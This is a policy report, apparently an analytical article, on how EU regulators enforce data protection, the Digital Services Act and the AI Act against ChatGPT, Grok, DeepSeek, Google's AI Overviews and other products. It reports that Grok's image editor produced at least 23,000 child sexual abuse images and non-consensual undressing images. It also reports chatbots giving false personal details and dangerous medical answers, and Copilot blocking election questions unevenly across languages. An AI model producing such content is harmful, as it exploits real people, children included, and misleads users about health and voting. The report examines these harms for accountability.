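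The social network X began using Europeans' public posts on 7 May 2024 to train Grok, the chatbot made by its sister company xAI. On 6 August, the DPC asked the Irish High Court for an urgent order under Ireland's data protection act. Two days later, X undertook to suspend its use of posts collected between 7 May and 1 August. On 4 September, X made the undertaking permanent and the case ended. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, no lead authority had used such powers against an AI company before.

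The court action was fast, but X had already been training Grok for three months when it began. Grok stayed online throughout. The case is separate from the 2026 investigation into images produced by Grok.

### DeepSeek and a company that won't cooperate

DeepSeek's chatbot became very popular in January 2025. On 28 January, the Garante asked the two Chinese companies behind it what personal data they collected, where they stored it and how they used it for training. The companies replied that they did not operate in Italy and that EU law did not apply to them. The Garante considered this completely inadequate, because the GDPR also covers foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU. On 30 January it ordered them to stop processing Italians' data.

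OpenAI negotiated its return in four weeks, but the DeepSeek order was still in force in March 2026, more than 13 months after it was issued. The Cross-Border Data Forum describes the service as effectively excluded from the Italian market. DeepSeek's app had disappeared from Italian app stores just before the order. An authority has no power over servers in China, so when a company doesn't cooperate, it depends on app stores and internet providers to block access to the service. People who have already installed an app may still be able to use it.

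DeepSeek has no EU establishment, and about a dozen European authorities are investigating it in parallel. *Establish, Then Escape?* points out that all of those cases could fail under the Rome court's reasoning if DeepSeek opened an EU office and obtained recognition a month before the first fine.

| Case | Legal form | Elapsed time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Italy, 2023 | Temporary order under Article 58 | 10 days from bug to order; 29 days from order to return | Returned with notices, objection forms and an age question |
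| Bard, Ireland, 2023 | Questions from the lead authority; no order | About a month's delay | Launched with more information and user controls |
| Meta AI training, Ireland, 2024–2025 | Pause agreed with the lead authority; no order | 347 days | Training began with more safeguards |
| Grok training, Ireland, 2024 | Urgent application to the High Court | 2 days to a first undertaking; 29 days to a permanent one | X stopped using the disputed posts; Grok stayed online |
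| DeepSeek, Italy, 2025 | Order under Article 58 | 2 days from first questions to order | Still in force in March 2026 |

Data protection authorities got the quickest results from companies that either had no lead authority or were taken to court. With Bard and Meta AI, the DPC relied on the company's willingness to wait. Companies are more willing to wait before a launch, when they have no European users of the product to lose.

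### False answers and harm to the press

Data protection law covers a false answer if it is about an identifiable person. Companies must keep personal data accurate, and the Garante cited that duty against ChatGPT. The security researcher Lukasz Olejnik complained in Poland about false biographical details, and in April 2024 noyb complained in Austria after ChatGPT repeatedly gave the wrong date of birth for a public figure. OpenAI said it could not correct the date but could block answers about the person. Blocking is a real remedy for someone whom a chatbot wrongly calls a criminal, but for a politician during an election campaign it would also remove accurate information.

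A wrong medicine dose or polling date is not personal data, so a data protection authority could act against such errors only indirectly. Someone who asks about a dose often reveals something about their own health, and the GDPR protects health data especially strictly. An authority could therefore restrict how an AI search service handles medical questions if the company has no valid legal basis for processing them. But once the company had fixed that, the service could resume giving the same wrong dose. If the authority then kept the restriction because of the errors, it would be using its powers for a purpose the law does not allow, and a court would probably annul the order.

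News publishers are in an even weaker position. Their articles contain plenty of personal data, but the GDPR protects the people described and gives newspapers no claim for lost visits. An order against training on personal data might incidentally reduce the use of some articles, but it would not affect summaries of reports on the weather or the steel market.

People harmed by an AI answer may do better in the ordinary courts. The law firm DLA Piper reports that a court has treated an AI-generated answer as the provider's own statement rather than a search result it had passed on, in what is believed to be the first ruling of its kind. The court also rejected a disclaimer as a defence. Companies that expect to pay for false answers have a reason to test their products more carefully, but such lawsuits normally start after somebody has been harmed.

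## What must a search engine do in the EU before adding AI answers?

The Digital Services Act (DSA) covers harms that data protection law mostly does not cover, such as harms to public health, elections and the press. But under the DSA, only services that the European Commission has designated must assess some new functions before launch, and ChatGPT search had been running for 22 months when the Commission designated it.

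### The assessment before a launch

Article 34 of the DSA, formally *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), requires every designated service to "diligently identify, analyse and assess" the systemic risks that arise from its design, functioning or use. It must do this by the day its duties begin, at least once a year afterwards, and before it deploys any function likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The risks include illegal content and harm to elections, public debate, public health, minors, people's mental wellbeing, and fundamental rights such as media pluralism. A wrong medicine dose in an AI answer would count as a risk to public health, and a loss of visits to small newspapers as a risk to media pluralism.

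The company first decides whether a new function is likely to have a critical impact. The Act does not define "critical", list such functions or set a threshold such as a number of users. Putting written answers above the links is an easy case, and Google did assess AI Overviews. Less visible changes are harder to classify. For example, Bing's behind-the-scenes use of language models changed which sources users saw without adding a function they could see. It cut low-authority content by 35% and increased authoritative content by 18%, Çetin and colleagues report.

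Model updates raise the same problem more often. The word "functionalities", read literally, might not cover a new model behind an unchanged search box. The law firm Slaughter and May expects the duty to be particularly burdensome for AI companies, because they change their products so quickly and have little guidance. MLex, a regulatory news service, has asked how far designation could delay new models in ChatGPT in Europe. The delay should be small if OpenAI can reuse the safety tests it already runs before a release. It would be larger if OpenAI had to study how every update affects elections or the press, because those effects take far longer to measure.

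The Commission can disagree with a company's decision afterwards. It can demand the documents and treat a missing or poor assessment as a breach in itself, as it does in its case against X over the chatbot Grok. In May 2026 it fined the shopping platform Temu €200 million for failing to assess the risks of illegal products, according to PPC Land (2026). That decision came 19 months after the Commission opened proceedings. The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide turnover, which gives a company like Google a strong reason to write an assessment before a big launch, but less reason to write one that is critical of its own product.

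### What the Commission receives, and when

Once the company has finished, Article 42 requires it to send a report of its results "without undue delay" to the Commission and to the digital services coordinator in its home country, the national authority responsible for the DSA. It must also keep the supporting documents for at least three years and hand them over on request. The public may see the results much later than the regulators do, because the company need not publish them until three months after it receives its next audit report. It may remove confidential information before publishing.

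The DSA sets no minimum time between the assessment and the launch, so the Commission may receive the report when people are already using the function. Unlike the consultation procedure in data protection law, the DSA also sets no deadline for the Commission to respond, and a lack of response neither blocks the launch nor approves it. Filing the report therefore does not protect the company, because the Commission can still open a case about the same function months later.

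A decent argument against giving the Commission a veto is that it is a political body, and a veto would invite the pressure on speech that critics of licensing fear. A short waiting period without a veto would avoid most of that problem and still give officials time to read the assessment and ask questions.

### Mitigation and the yearly audit

Article 35 requires a company that finds a systemic risk to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective mitigation measures". These must fit the specific risks identified, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. The company may change the service's design, algorithms, content moderation or advertising, test its systems more thoroughly, or add protection for minors.

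A company that adds AI answers to search chooses its own mitigation measures. It could withhold AI answers on voting rules, show links more prominently or apply stricter sourcing standards to medical questions. The Commission can argue later that the choice was inadequate, but the terms "reasonable" and "proportionate" in Article 35 leave the company plenty of room to defend a mild measure. If Google found that AI Overviews reduced visits to newspapers, it could respond with larger links. Publishers might think that only an opt-out or payment would be effective, and Article 35 doesn't settle whether larger links would be enough.

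Article 37 also requires the company to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor checks whether the company has met its duties under the DSA, including risk assessment and mitigation, and any promises it has made under codes of conduct. The company must give the auditor access to relevant data and premises and answer questions. If the auditor recommends changes, the company has one month to report what it has done or plans to do. It may reject a recommendation, but it must explain why and describe any alternative, according to *ChatGPT Is Now a VLOSE Under the DSA*, a guide by the compliance company Kaamel.

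*ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) points out that the companies select their own auditors. The Act partly limits the resulting conflict of interest. Auditors must not accept a fee that depends on the result, audit a company to which they sold related services in the previous year, or audit the same company for more than ten years in a row.

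The audit also differs considerably from a pre-market audit of answers. The auditor mainly judges whether the company met its legal duties over the past year. The Act sets no maximum error rate for medical answers and does not require the auditor to grade a random sample of them. A function that launches just after one audit may run for most of a year before the next audit covers it, and a negative opinion does not suspend the function. The audit can still be useful because the auditor sees internal tests and records that outsiders can't, and the Commission can use the findings in its own case.

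### Google's assessment of AI Overviews

Google submitted an ad hoc risk assessment before it launched AI Overviews in the EU in March 2025. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed this in a written answer to the European Parliament on 7 August 2025, according to *Google’s AI Overviews face EU compliance review under EU’s DSA* (Ferrari, 2025). The Commission was still reviewing the feature then, more than four months after the launch.

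Google did not have to publish the assessment before the launch. Newspapers that expected to lose readers had no right to see how Google had judged that risk or what it planned to do about it. They could only complain afterwards, as several national groups did.

FIEG, the Italian federation of newspaper publishers, complained on 16 October 2025 to AGCOM, Italy's communications regulator and digital services coordinator. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Ai Overviews, Fieg complaint to Agcom* reports that publishers in other EU countries took similar action, and that they and FIEG wanted the Commission to open proceedings. FIEG argued that a search engine should send people to the sites that produce information, and that AI Overviews replaced those sites. It also said that publishers could not effectively keep their articles out of AI Overviews without risking their place in ordinary search results.

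AGCOM sent Google questions on 26 November about its use of data, choice of sources, dealings with publishers and checks on answers. Google replied in January 2026 that AGCOM had no power to demand most of this information, but it answered anyway "in a spirit of loyal cooperation and good faith" (translated). It said that AI Overviews and AI Mode were functions of Google Search, not separate services, and that they used the same ranking systems as the ordinary results and continued to send valuable traffic to publishers. Google also mentioned that it had started a pilot programme of commercial partnerships with news publishers in December 2025.

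Google's description of AI Overviews and AI Mode as functions of Google Search helps its critics. If the description is correct, the duties of a designated search engine apply to both features from launch, and nobody has to count their users separately.

On 29 April 2026, AGCOM's *Delibera n. 104/26/CONS* (2026) referred both functions to the Commission. AGCOM found that Google's replies had clarified the facts but had not fully resolved its concerns, especially about the variety of news sources. It objected that AI Overviews came bundled with ordinary search, so users never chose to turn them on. It also worried that small publishers, and the minority views they carry, might disappear from the AI answers. The referral cites Articles 34 and 35, and Article 27 on explaining how a service ranks and recommends content.

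| Date | Step in the Italian case |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | AI Overviews become available in Italy |
| 16 October 2025 | FIEG complains to AGCOM |
| 26 November 2025 | AGCOM sends questions to Google |
| 12 January 2026 | AGCOM registers Google's reply |
| 29 April 2026 | AGCOM refers the matter to the Commission |

AGCOM made the referral 195 days after the complaint, when AI Overviews had been available in Italy for about 13 months. A referral under Article 65 only asks the Commission to assess the matter. It doesn't suspend the feature, and the article sets no deadline for an answer. Germany's coordinator, the Bundesnetzagentur, had sent the Commission a similar request after complaints from German press and media associations.

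AGCOM board member Elisa Giomi voted against the decision, objecting to what she called AGCOM's "protectionist role in the interests of publishers" (Il Sole 24 Ore, *Google, Agcom takes AI search to the EU Commission*, 2026). Her objection has some basis, since the traffic figures AGCOM relied on came from FIEG and an association of Catholic weeklies. But Agarwal and Sen's randomised experiment, which publishers did not run, also found that Overviews reduce clicks.

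It is hard to say how many lost clicks amount to a systemic risk to media pluralism. Falling income at a large newspaper group is a commercial harm, and Article 34 of the DSA does not guarantee anyone's revenue. The case for a systemic risk would be much stronger if many local papers closed and readers had fewer independent sources. AGCOM, the Italian communications regulator, had no automatic right to see whether Google had examined this risk, because Google must send its assessment only to the Commission and Ireland's Digital Services Coordinator.

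Vetted researchers can also request internal data from a designated service under Article 40, and AlgorithmWatch is using this right to study whether AI Overviews harm media pluralism (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). This research may eventually provide more evidence than the complaints did, but the procedure has started slowly. PPC Land reports that Germany's coordinator had received eight applications by the end of 2025, and that the applicants withdrew six of them.

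### Why designation comes first

The duties in Articles 34, 35 and 37 begin four months after the Commission notifies a company that its service has been designated. Until then, only the DSA's lighter general rules apply. Microsoft did not have to assess Bing's chatbot before opening it to the public in February 2023, because the Commission did not designate Bing and Google Search until 25 April that year.

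The rule spares small companies a heavy cost. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) cites estimates of the cost to a single large platform, ranging from $150 million (from the research arm of a technology industry association) to €260 million a year (from the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation). But the rule treats similar launches differently. Google must assess a major new AI function before anyone in the EU uses it, while a new chatbot can reach 45 million monthly users in the EU and keep growing while the Commission decides how to classify it.

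ChatGPT averaged 41.3 million monthly users in the six months to March 2025, just below the threshold of 45 million. Because use was growing fast, the number for March was almost certainly above the threshold, though the formal process took much longer.

- 22 October 2025: OpenAI publishes an average of 120.4 million monthly EU users for the six months to September. The Commission says it is assessing the figure.
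- First quarter of 2026: The Commission's target for finishing the procedure, according to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*, passes without a decision.
- 27 April 2026: OpenAI reports about 159 million users. The Commission is still assessing whether the strictest rules can apply, as Brandstätter (2026), in *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law*, reports.
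- 31 August 2026: The Commission designates ChatGPT as a very large online search engine.
- 31 December 2026: The four months run out, if OpenAI received the decision on the day of the announcement.

The European Commission's press release, *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, gives the deadline as "by January 2027". PPC Land, reporting on the day of the announcement, gave the end of December. The two dates agree if notification took place on 31 August, because the four months then expire at the end of 31 December and the duties apply from the start of January. The press release doesn't give the day of notification, and a later one would move the date further into January. MLex's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox receive designations under EU’s DSA* (2026), published the same day, gave the end of November, which can't be right because it is only three months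 after the announcement.

By that count, the duties start 435 days after OpenAI first reported a figure above the threshold. The designation procedure took 313 of those days. In August 2026, weeks before the designation, OpenAI began showing advertisements to European users of ChatGPT's free version and its Go plan. Because it was not yet designated, it did not need an ad hoc assessment first. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that OpenAI will now have to cover its advertising system in its risk assessment and publish a searchable archive of the ads.

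### Is a chatbot a search engine?

Most of the delay seems to have come from how the DSA defines the services it covers, since the user numbers were far above its threshold. When OpenAI published its figure in October 2025, the Commission said that large AI models could fall under the DSA if a company built them into another service, according to Agence Europe's *With its 120 million monthly users, ChatGPT could be included in platforms*. That description fits AI Overviews well enough, but it left open how to treat a chatbot with its own search function.

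Article 3(j) defines an online search engine as an intermediary service that lets users enter queries to search "in principle, all websites" and returns results "in any format". The phrase "in any format" is the best argument for including ChatGPT, because it means that a service does not have to show a list of links. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) also points to recital 119 of the AI Act, which treats a chatbot that searches websites and combines what it finds into one answer as a possible search engine. The paper adds that ChatGPT search's legal status does not change when websites opt out of it. Google also leaves out most of the web's pages and is still accepted as a search engine.

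The word "intermediary" causes more trouble. The DSA divides intermediaries into services that transmit other people's information, store it temporarily or host it, but does not say which group search engines belong to. Lorente and Gardhouse put them in the hosting group because they store users' queries to improve and personalise results. This argument is somewhat strained, since people type a query to get an answer and hardly think they are asking Google to store it. But if the argument fails, that is as much a problem for Google Search as for ChatGPT, so its failure is a poor reason to treat them differently.

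The Commission's reading is probably right for ChatGPT with web search turned on. A better objection to it is that ChatGPT writes its own text rather than passing on what others have published, as an intermediary does. At least one court has already treated an AI answer as the provider's own statement. But this objection would also apply to AI Overviews, and excluding every search engine that writes answers would remove the DSA's risk duties just as the risks change.

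Classifying ChatGPT as a search engine is harder to defend when it answers from its training alone. Lorente and Gardhouse argue that a model serves the same purpose as an index because it stores knowledge from much of the internet and retrieves it on request. People may well use it that way, but the definition requires a search of websites, and a model answering only from its training doesn't search any. The DSA's rule for counting users also refers to information that a search engine has indexed and shows on its interface.

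According to Verfassungsblog, no court had ruled on how the definition applies to generative AI by February 2026. Amazon and Zalando challenged their designations, and the EU's General Court dismissed both cases in 2025, but those cases concerned online shops and do not settle what counts as a search.

### Does the designation cover the whole chatbot?

The Commission designated ChatGPT by name and did not limit the announcement to the search function. Kaamel noted that the Commission had not yet published the decision itself in early September, so its detailed reasoning was unavailable. MLex reports that a cross-party group of EU lawmakers has asked whether search and conversation are one service or two, and whether treating them as two would leave gaps.

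A narrow reading has some support. The designation was based on 159.1 million users of ChatGPT search, and Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that they are only part of ChatGPT's EU audience. They also cite Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not its private messages. Lorente and Gardhouse cite a figure of 46% for the share of ChatGPT queries that use search, so a narrow reading could leave more than half of queries outside the designation.

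The broad reading relies on Article 34, which requires a company to assess its service and "related systems". Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case for treating the chat function as such a system. They add that even if it isn't one, the underlying model's design and training affect the search answers, so an assessment of search would have to examine that design and training anyway.

For factual questions the broad reading makes more sense. ChatGPT determines automatically when to search, and a user who asks about a polling date may not notice whether it did. If only answers based on a web search counted, OpenAI could reduce its duties by having the model search less often, which would probably make the answers worse. The connection to search is weaker when somebody asks ChatGPT to rewrite a job application or talks to it about a divorce. But a chatbot seems most likely to affect a teenager's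 mental health in private conversations, and harm to mental health is also on the DSA's list of risks. OpenAI will have to decide whether to include those conversations in its first risk assessment, which is due by the time its duties begin.

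## How fast can the Commission suspend a feature under the Digital Services Act?

In April 2024, TikTok switched off a new feature in the EU seven days after the European Commission first asked about its risks. The Commission didn't have to issue a suspension order because TikTok acted under the threat of one. The investigation into Grok, the chatbot on X, had been open for more than ten months by early December 2026 without a decision. Both cases fell under the DSA, which gives the Commission powers ranging from sending a company questions to asking that a court block a whole service.

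### The powers, roughly in order of force

| Power | What the Commission needs | Procedure and time limits | Effect on a feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information request (Article 67) | A stated purpose; no open case | The Commission sets a "reasonable period" for the reply | None directly |
| Formal proceedings (Article 66) | Suspicion of a breach | Notice to the company and national coordinators; no deadline for finishing | None directly |
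| Interim measure (Article 70) | Open proceedings, a breach at first sight, and urgency because users risk serious damage | No fixed notice period; the order lasts for a set time and is renewable | Can suspend it |
| Binding commitments (Article 71) | An offer from the company during proceedings | No deadline | Whatever the company promises, including withdrawal |
| Non-compliance decision and fine (Articles 73 and 74) | Proof of a breach | Preliminary findings, then at least 14 days to reply; no deadline for the decision | The company must end the breach within a "reasonable period" |
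| Crisis mechanism (Article 36) | A serious threat to public security or public health; no breach | A recommendation from the national coordinators; three months, extendable by up to three more | The company must limit the threat but chooses how |
| Court-ordered blocking (Articles 51 and 82) | A continuing breach that causes serious harm and involves a crime threatening life or safety, with all other powers exhausted | At least 14 working days for comments, then an action plan, then a court; four weeks at a time | Blocks the service |

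The Commission can request information from a company before it opens a case. Under the Act's final text, published by the Council of the EU, a company that gives a misleading answer risks a fine of up to 1% of its annual turnover. If the Commission makes the request by formal decision, it can also fine the company for not replying and add daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. It can also inspect offices, demand an explanation of an algorithm and order a company to keep its documents. These steps don't suspend a feature, but they signal to the company that a case may follow.

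The Commission must open formal proceedings before it can order an interim measure or accept binding commitments. Opening proceedings doesn't itself stop a feature, but the Commission can threaten an interim measure on the same day.

Of these powers, only an interim measure lets the Commission itself switch off a feature within days. It requires a "prima facie" finding, meaning that the evidence points to a breach before the Commission has investigated fully. According to *DSA Recital 142*, part of the Act's preamble, the power is meant to prevent developments that would be hard to reverse with a final decision. Companies are guaranteed 14 days to reply before final decisions and fines, but not before interim measures. They still have a general right to be heard, but the Commission can set a much shorter deadline. A company that ignores the order risks the DSA's maximum fine. National coordinators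 cannot use their own interim powers to enforce the duties on systemic risk, because only the Commission enforces those.

Final decisions have taken years. The Commission opened its first case against X in December 2023, sent preliminary findings in July 2024 and fined the company €120 million on 5 December 2025. *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) lists this as the first non-compliance decision under the Act. It concerned misleading blue checkmarks, a deficient advertising archive and poor data access for researchers, all of which are easier to prove than a failure to manage a systemic risk.

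The fine did not produce immediate changes at X. A company that breaks one of the duties reserved for the largest services must draw up an action plan. The board of national coordinators then has a month to comment, and the Commission has another month to decide. The Commission announced that it had accepted X's plan on 16 July 2026, more than seven months after the fine (European Commission, *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026). *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that X has also asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision to fine it, and that the US Justice Department applied in September to support X.

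Meta's case over scam advertisements has been slower still. The Commission opened it in April 2024 and issued preliminary findings on 3 December 2026 (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Meta can now reply, so a final decision is still some time away. At that pace, the version of an AI search feature that prompted an ordinary case could easily be replaced before the case ends.

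The crisis mechanism can work quickly, because the national coordinators must vote within 48 hours of the Commission's request and nobody has to prove a breach. EU legislators added it in response to Russia's war against Ukraine, according to a European Parliament summary. False AI answers about treatment during an epidemic might qualify as a serious threat to public health. False answers about a polling date probably would not qualify, because the Act lists elections separately from public security among its systemic risks. The company chooses its own measures, and the Commission can tell it to reconsider them but cannot use this power to make it switch off AI answers.

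Blocking is a last resort and is poorly suited to AI search. It is allowed only where a criminal offence threatens someone's life or safety, which few wrong answers would involve. It would also take a search engine's ordinary results offline.

### TikTok Lite's reward scheme

TikTok launched TikTok Lite, a separate version of its app, in France and Spain in April 2024. Adult users earned points for watching and liking videos, following accounts and inviting friends. They could exchange the points for Amazon vouchers, PayPal gift cards or TikTok's own currency. The Commission feared the scheme was addictive and suspected TikTok's age checks were too weak to keep children out. When it opened the case, the European Commission (2024) gave TikTok a series of very short deadlines.

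- 17 April: The Commission asks for the risk assessment for TikTok Lite by the next day. TikTok misses the deadline.
- 22 April: The Commission opens formal proceedings, demands the assessment by 23 April and announces that it intends to suspend the reward scheme. TikTok has until 24 April to defend itself against the suspension and until 3 May to supply other information.
- 24 April: TikTok suspends the scheme voluntarily.
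- 5 August: The Commission accepts TikTok's binding promise to withdraw the scheme from the EU permanently and not to launch another that would get around the withdrawal.

The Commission took 105 days to close its TikTok Lite case, the first it closed under the DSA (European Commission, *TikTok commits to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite Rewards programme from the EU*, 2024).

The Commission could act this quickly because the assessment was missing. TikTok should have assessed the scheme before launching it, but a senior official said in Agence Europe's *TikTok lambasted for second time by EU* that it had not supplied a single document. That was enough to establish a prima facie breach. To show urgency, the Commission cited "risks of serious damage for the mental health of users" and did not have to show that anyone had become addicted.

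The planned order was also narrow. It would have suspended the reward scheme "pending the assessment of its safety" and left the rest of the app running. In effect, the Commission was about to impose a pre-market check on a product already in use. An equivalent order for AI search would suspend AI answers to medical questions and leave the ordinary results available.

TikTok had little to lose by suspending the scheme, which was only weeks old and ran in two countries. It did so before the Commission adopted the order, so no court decided in this case how much evidence of urgency the Commission needs.

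### Bing and election questions

The Commission's early questions about AI search did not lead to a threat of suspension. On 14 March 2024, it asked Bing, Google Search and six large social and video platforms how they managed the risks of generative AI. Microsoft left some internal documents and data out of its reply. On 17 May, the Commission demanded them by formal decision and set a deadline of 27 May, ten days before voting began in the European elections. It asked about Copilot and Bing's image generator because it was concerned that false answers, deepfakes and automated manipulation could mislead voters.

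An information request cannot require a company to block anything. Microsoft had meanwhile made Copilot decline many election questions and direct people to ordinary Bing search. It is hard to tell how much the Commission's questions influenced this change, because Microsoft also had good reason to act after the chatbot's poor results in the previous autumn's election test, and it had an American election to prepare for.

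AI Forensics, which had helped run that test, found that the block was inconsistent. Copilot refused most election questions in English but far fewer in some other languages, including German. Çetin and colleagues classify blockers like this as content filtering, which often consists of improvised changes to a system already in use.

The case did not become a formal investigation that year. The Commission's August 2024 list of open DSA proceedings included X, TikTok, AliExpress and Meta, but not Microsoft. The episode still shows that a company can quickly restrict AI answers on one subject without an order or closing its search engine. A regulator that relied on such a block would need to test it in every official language, because a few questions in English would have made Copilot's block look much more effective than it was.

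### Grok on X

X has been building Grok into its platform since 2024 and made it free for all users that December, according to PPC Land's *Europe confronts X over Grok risks*. The Commission sent X questions about Grok in September 2025. The larger scandal began around the turn of the year, after Grok gained an "edit image" button. Users could upload or select a photo of a real person and type a prompt such as "put her in a bikini", according to a report carried by LexisNexis.

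*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that Grok produced at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, which users spread on X. The figure comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. Many other images showed women undressed without their consent.

On 5 January 2026, the Commission called the images unlawful and appalling. Three days later it ordered X to keep all internal documents and data about Grok until the end of the year, extending a 2025 order about X's algorithms, according to GDN Online's *EU Commission has ordered X to retain all Grok documents*. The order preserved evidence but did not restrict the chatbot, and the Commission had not yet opened an investigation into Grok.

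X first limited Grok's image editing to paying users (Rankin, *EU launches inquiry into X over sexually explicit images*, 2026). By 14 January, it had said it was introducing technical measures to stop anyone, including subscribers, from using Grok to edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing such as bikinis (Euronews, *X bans sexually explicit Grok deepfakes*, 2026). The Commission said it would check whether the changes worked and would use the DSA's "full enforcement toolbox" if they did not (Reuters, *EU will carefully assess X's promised changes to Grok, spokesperson says*, 2026).

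On 26 January 2026, the European Commission opened formal proceedings against X (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The investigation covers whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of Grok, including illegal content, violence against women and harm to people's wellbeing, and whether X sent the Commission an ad hoc risk assessment before adding Grok functions with a critical impact on X's risks. The Commission had already raised the second question about TikTok Lite's reward scheme and was now applying it to generative AI.

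The case was still undecided on 3 December 2026, 311 days after it opened. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a possible risk. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material on X as a "low risk item". Grok's absence from the reports raises the legal question of whether a company can leave a chatbot out of its assessment by treating it as a separate product. The same question matters for AI search. Vergnolle examined the three variants in which X and its sister company offer Grok and concluded that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have assessed it.

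The order to preserve documents expires at the end of December, so the Commission will have to extend it again if it wants X to keep them while the investigation continues. A separate EU ban on AI tools that create sexual deepfakes took effect in the same week that Vergnolle's article appeared.

### Why did TikTok Lite move faster?

| Step | TikTok Lite | Grok's image editing |
|---|---|---|
| The Commission first responds to the problem | 17 April 2024 | 5 January 2026 |
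| Formal proceedings | 5 days later | 21 days later |
| The company suspends or promises to restrict the function | 7 days later | 9 days later |
| End of the case | 110 days later | Still open after 332 days |

The companies responded at a similar pace. TikTok acted two days after the Commission threatened an interim measure, and X promised to restrict Grok's image editing before proceedings had started. But X was under pressure from officials around the world, so the Commission's actions don't fully explain its promise. X also restricted only one use of Grok, whereas TikTok withdrew its whole reward scheme.

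X also seems to have had no assessment for Grok, so the missing assessment does not explain why the formal cases went so differently. But a suspension would have disrupted X more, because Grok wrote text, made images and added context to posts, and PPC Land reports that X's main feed used technology based on it. The Commission could have avoided most of that disruption by threatening to suspend only the image editing.

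X's changes also weakened the case for urgency, because after 14 January the Commission would have had to show that serious damage was still likely despite the new restrictions. The Commission said it could still order interim measures if X did not make meaningful adjustments (Mann, 2026, *EC probes Grok, X*). Judging by the dates alone, I think its best opportunity was the week of 5 January, when the images were still spreading.

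The US administration's pressure to scale back DSA enforcement, which Vergnolle describes as intense, may also have delayed the Grok case, but no public evidence shows that it did. The Commission has also been slow with companies from outside the US. It opened proceedings on TikTok's addictive design and harmful content in February 2024 but did not publish *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* until November 2026. Ten months without a decision is normal for a DSA case, and TikTok Lite is the exception.

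### Would a harmful search answer be urgent enough?

One false answer would almost certainly not justify an interim measure. The DSA doesn't prohibit search engines from making mistakes, so the Commission would have to find that the company had failed to assess or reduce a systemic risk. If the company had launched a major AI feature without any assessment, the Commission could act as quickly as it did with TikTok. But Google submitted an assessment of AI Overviews, so the Commission would have to argue that the assessment or Google's safeguards were inadequate.

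Recent cases suggest how the Commission might find fault with a company's risk assessment. Sarah K's *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (2026) notes that the Commission faulted the shopping platform Temu for relying on general information about online retail instead of examining its own service. The Commission also called Meta's assessment of children under 13 on Facebook and Instagram "incomplete and arbitrary", partly because Meta had not properly considered outside evidence. An assessment of AI Overviews that ignored published tests of their health answers would be open to the same criticism. But officials need more time to find faults in an assessment than to notice that it is missing.

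Dangerous medical answers could meet the test in Article 70, which requires only a risk of serious damage. Agnoli and colleagues found such answers among AI Overviews but did not show how many people follow them. However, the Commission had no victims to point to in the TikTok case either.

Google would probably respond by removing the answers that the Commission had complained about. The Commission would then have to show that the underlying fault remained, as testers could by rewording their questions after Google removed some AI Overviews about liver tests. The Commission would be wise to prepare new test questions before threatening a suspension. A suspension limited to medical answers would be much easier to defend as proportionate than one covering every subject.

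A wrong polling date fits the purpose of interim measures even better, because no later decision can restore a missed vote. But if the error appeared three days before an election, the order might well come too late. Even with TikTok, a week passed between the first request and the suspension, and a company that resisted could take longer. Blocking AI answers about voting procedures weeks in advance, as Microsoft tried to do with Copilot, would be more reliable if someone tested the block in each language.

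News publishers would have the most trouble relying on Article 70. It protects "recipients of the service", which for a search engine most naturally means the people who search. The Act's rules for counting a search engine's active users also leave out the owners of the websites it lists. Publishers could argue that readers suffer when newspapers close, but that damage builds up over years. AI Overviews had also been available in parts of the EU for more than a year and a half by December 2026, so it would be hard to convince a court that the matter had suddenly become urgent.

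The Commission cannot yet use the TikTok approach against ChatGPT. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the Commission and OpenAI have treated ChatGPT as subject to the DSA's general duties for search engines since 2024, but those duties do not include risk assessments. OpenAI's duty to assess systemic risks starts around the turn of the year. If OpenAI then launches a major new search function without an assessment, the Commission can demand one within a day and threaten within a week to suspend the function.

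## Can the EU keep a general-purpose model off the market?

A company does not need permission to put a general-purpose AI model on the EU market. The AI Act requires it to document the model first and, for the most powerful models, to notify the European Commission and assess the risks. It can then launch without waiting for a reply. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to request that a company withdraw a model, and to fine the company if it refuses. The Commission has also given itself the power to order a model off the market in urgent cases, although a court may strike that power down. By early December 2026 it had not announced any such request or order.

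### Duties before a launch

Every provider of a general-purpose model must write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the model's training data. A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU before the launch. Providers only have to share the technical documentation if the AI Office or a national authority asks for it.

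The Act sets stricter rules for models with "systemic risk". It presumes a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, and the Commission can add others. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. Companies plan their computing well ahead, so the notice may arrive months before launch. It may be the EU's earliest official warning of a new model, but it does not start a waiting period.

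Article 55 requires the provider of such a model to evaluate it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and to assess and reduce its systemic risks. The provider must also secure the model against theft and report serious incidents. Under the Act's preamble, the provider should evaluate the model especially before its first launch. The provider does this work itself and decides when it has done enough.

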